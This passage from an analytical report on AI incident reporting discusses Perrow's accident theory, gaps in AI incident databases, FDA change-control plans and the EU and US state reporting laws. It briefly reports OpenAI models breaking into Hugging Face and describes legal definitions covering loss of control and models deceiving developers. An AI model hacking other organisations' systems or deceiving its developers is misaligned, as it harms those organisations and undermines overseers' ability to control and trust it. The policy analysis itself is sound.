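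The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organisation could learn to prevent such accidents. He studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argued that major accidents are close to inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw, and if the system is also tightly coupled, a fault in one part affects others before people can step in. Eventually several small faults, each harmless alone, coincide and cause an accident. Studying each fault separately won't reveal the combination, and each added safety device can itself interact with the other parts.

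Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment, while tight coupling requires drilled procedures under central control. Supporters of the high-reliability view reply that aircraft carrier crews manage both by following strict routines in ordinary operations and deferring to the most knowledgeable person when something goes wrong.

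Claude Code's memory bug fits Perrow's description well, since it appeared only in idle sessions and an unrelated experiment helped to hide it. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged AI models to be complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems then connected one model to another, but they expected this to change. Many agents in 2026 are much more tightly coupled, since they use tools, act on live systems and have other models check their work. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks a person to confirm an action, though this works only if the person reads the screen before approving.

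Neither side has conclusive evidence. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so they can't tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Perrow claims that an accident will come if a system runs long enough, but he gives no rate, which makes the claim hard to refute. The two sides agree more than they seem to about where to avoid a technology. Dietterich argues against using AI where the organisation around it can't be reliable, and gives the example of face recognition in police body cameras. In 15 deployments at public events, South Wales Police caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms. An officer facing someone who may be armed could not check each alarm the way officers at a desk could.

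Rapid updates strengthen Perrow's side of the argument. A near miss at a power plant is worth studying for years because the plant keeps the same valves, whereas one with an AI agent may involve a version that disappears in two months. Each release also creates new combinations of model, instructions and tools. Operators should still collect near misses, since some tendencies persist across versions, but limiting what an agent can do without pausing protects them even against combinations nobody has seen.

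*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that organisations keep lessons current by making near misses easy to report, protecting the people who report them, and turning the reports into new tests, changed interfaces and guidance for operators. No trial has tested this proposal, but it addresses the problem that a filed report becomes outdated along with the system version it describes.

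### What incident databases record

Anyone can already search public collections of AI failures, the two best known being the AI Incident Database (AIID), which held 759 incidents in September 2024, and the AIAAIC Repository, which held 1,009. Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared their fields in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. Both databases recorded the date, the developer and the organisation using the system, but had no field for the system's version or the incident's cause or severity.

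A reader usually can't tell from an entry in a shared incident database whether the failure still exists. An entry that names only ChatGPT could refer to any of several models offered under that name in the same year. The date helps if the provider publishes when each version was in use, but not if the provider updated the model without announcing it. Adding a version field would not solve this, because the person reporting the incident often doesn't know the version. Providers could show a version code with every answer for users to copy into their reports.

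Public records of security flaws in ordinary software normally list the affected versions and often the one that contains the repair, so a company can compare them with what it has installed. With an AI model, someone has to rerun the failed case on the new version to find out whether the failure is gone. A useful record of an AI failure would therefore include the case, the instructions and settings, and the result and date of the latest rerun. Companies will often object to publishing their instructions or customers' data, and a repeatable example of an attack would help attackers. An independent body that stored the cases privately and published only the results might avoid both problems.

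For incidents involving agents, public databases lack much more than the version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that they also lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that investigators need to find a cause. Developers may have all of this, but outsiders can't examine it. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), entries in the AIID rest on media reports that generally contain too little technical detail to begin with. Researchers have used some entries to sort failures into types and to anticipate problems in new systems, but only in narrow technical fields. This is evidence that the records help researchers, but not that they help operators avoid failures.

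Incident databases cover near misses less well. The AIID accepts cases of near harm and has a field for people who were "nearly harmed", so *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) slightly overstates the problem when it says that such databases don't track near misses. But journalists seldom hear of cases like an invented tax number that a clerk caught in time.

Incident counts are also a poor guide to which system is safer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a more harmful system can look the same as a more widely used one. If one version has 100 reported failures in ten million uses and its successor has 30 in one million, the successor has fewer reports but fails three times as often. The counts depend on contributors' habits too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters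 had supplied more than 70% of the AIID's incidents, so a rise in reports of one kind of failure may only mean that one of them became interested in it.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Laws can require developers to disclose what they would otherwise keep to themselves. The most detailed rules on changes apply to medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

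- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

Suppose the readmission classifier were a regulated device and its plan allowed retraining on new patient records. The protocol could require each retrained version to reach a minimum score when tested separately on elderly patients. The version in the doctor's example would fail that test even though its overall accuracy had risen. The manufacturer would also have decided in advance how to tell hospitals about a version that passed.

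The plans are optional, and a change outside the plan may need a new application. They work best for changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as new training data for one task. A company that builds a device on someone else's general-purpose model would struggle to describe that model's next version in advance.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Rules for AI in general are newer, and several have yet to take effect.

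| Law | Status in December 2026 | Incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| EU, high-risk systems | Main rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Within 15 days, sooner for the gravest cases |
| California | In force | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours |
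| Illinois | Starts on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Required for critical safety incidents |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and, until it has informed the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This restriction matters for products that change every few weeks, because a quick repair can erase the version that failed.

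These duties probably have no practical effect yet. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider could therefore have a reason to delay a large improvement or call it a small one, much as some software developers relabelled their launches as "flag flips" to avoid review.

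The EU did not delay its rules for general-purpose models, as National Law Review points out. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that use those models have no such duty, so a near miss in an accounts department would normally go unreported.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* overlooks this law when it says that no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI incident reports in May.) According to McGuireWoods (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The Illinois law has a similar requirement, and the law firm Clark Hill lists the basic contents: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses,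 restrictions and contact details. An operator could read all of this without learning which failures had changed. The rule also applies only to models, so it probably wouldn't cover a new system prompt or a lower default effort, changes that caused much of the trouble with Claude Code.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said that this did not meet the threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could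 get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

A higher reporting threshold can help officials notice serious incidents, which they might miss among thousands of minor reports. But nobody is hurt in a near miss, so a law that requires reports only when someone is injured will collect few reports of near misses. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

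The New York and Illinois laws will add little for operators at first. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72-hour limit comes from CIO Dive's account of the earlier version. Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits, but only from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

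Developers and members of the public can file confidential incident reports through a website run by California's emergency services office, Cal OES. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The description might name the model version, but it doesn't have to. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that combines the details and removes the names. Only a few companies build frontier models, so naming a version would usually identify the developer. The summary will therefore probably leave out the version, which an operator would need to know to tell whether a failure affects the one she uses.
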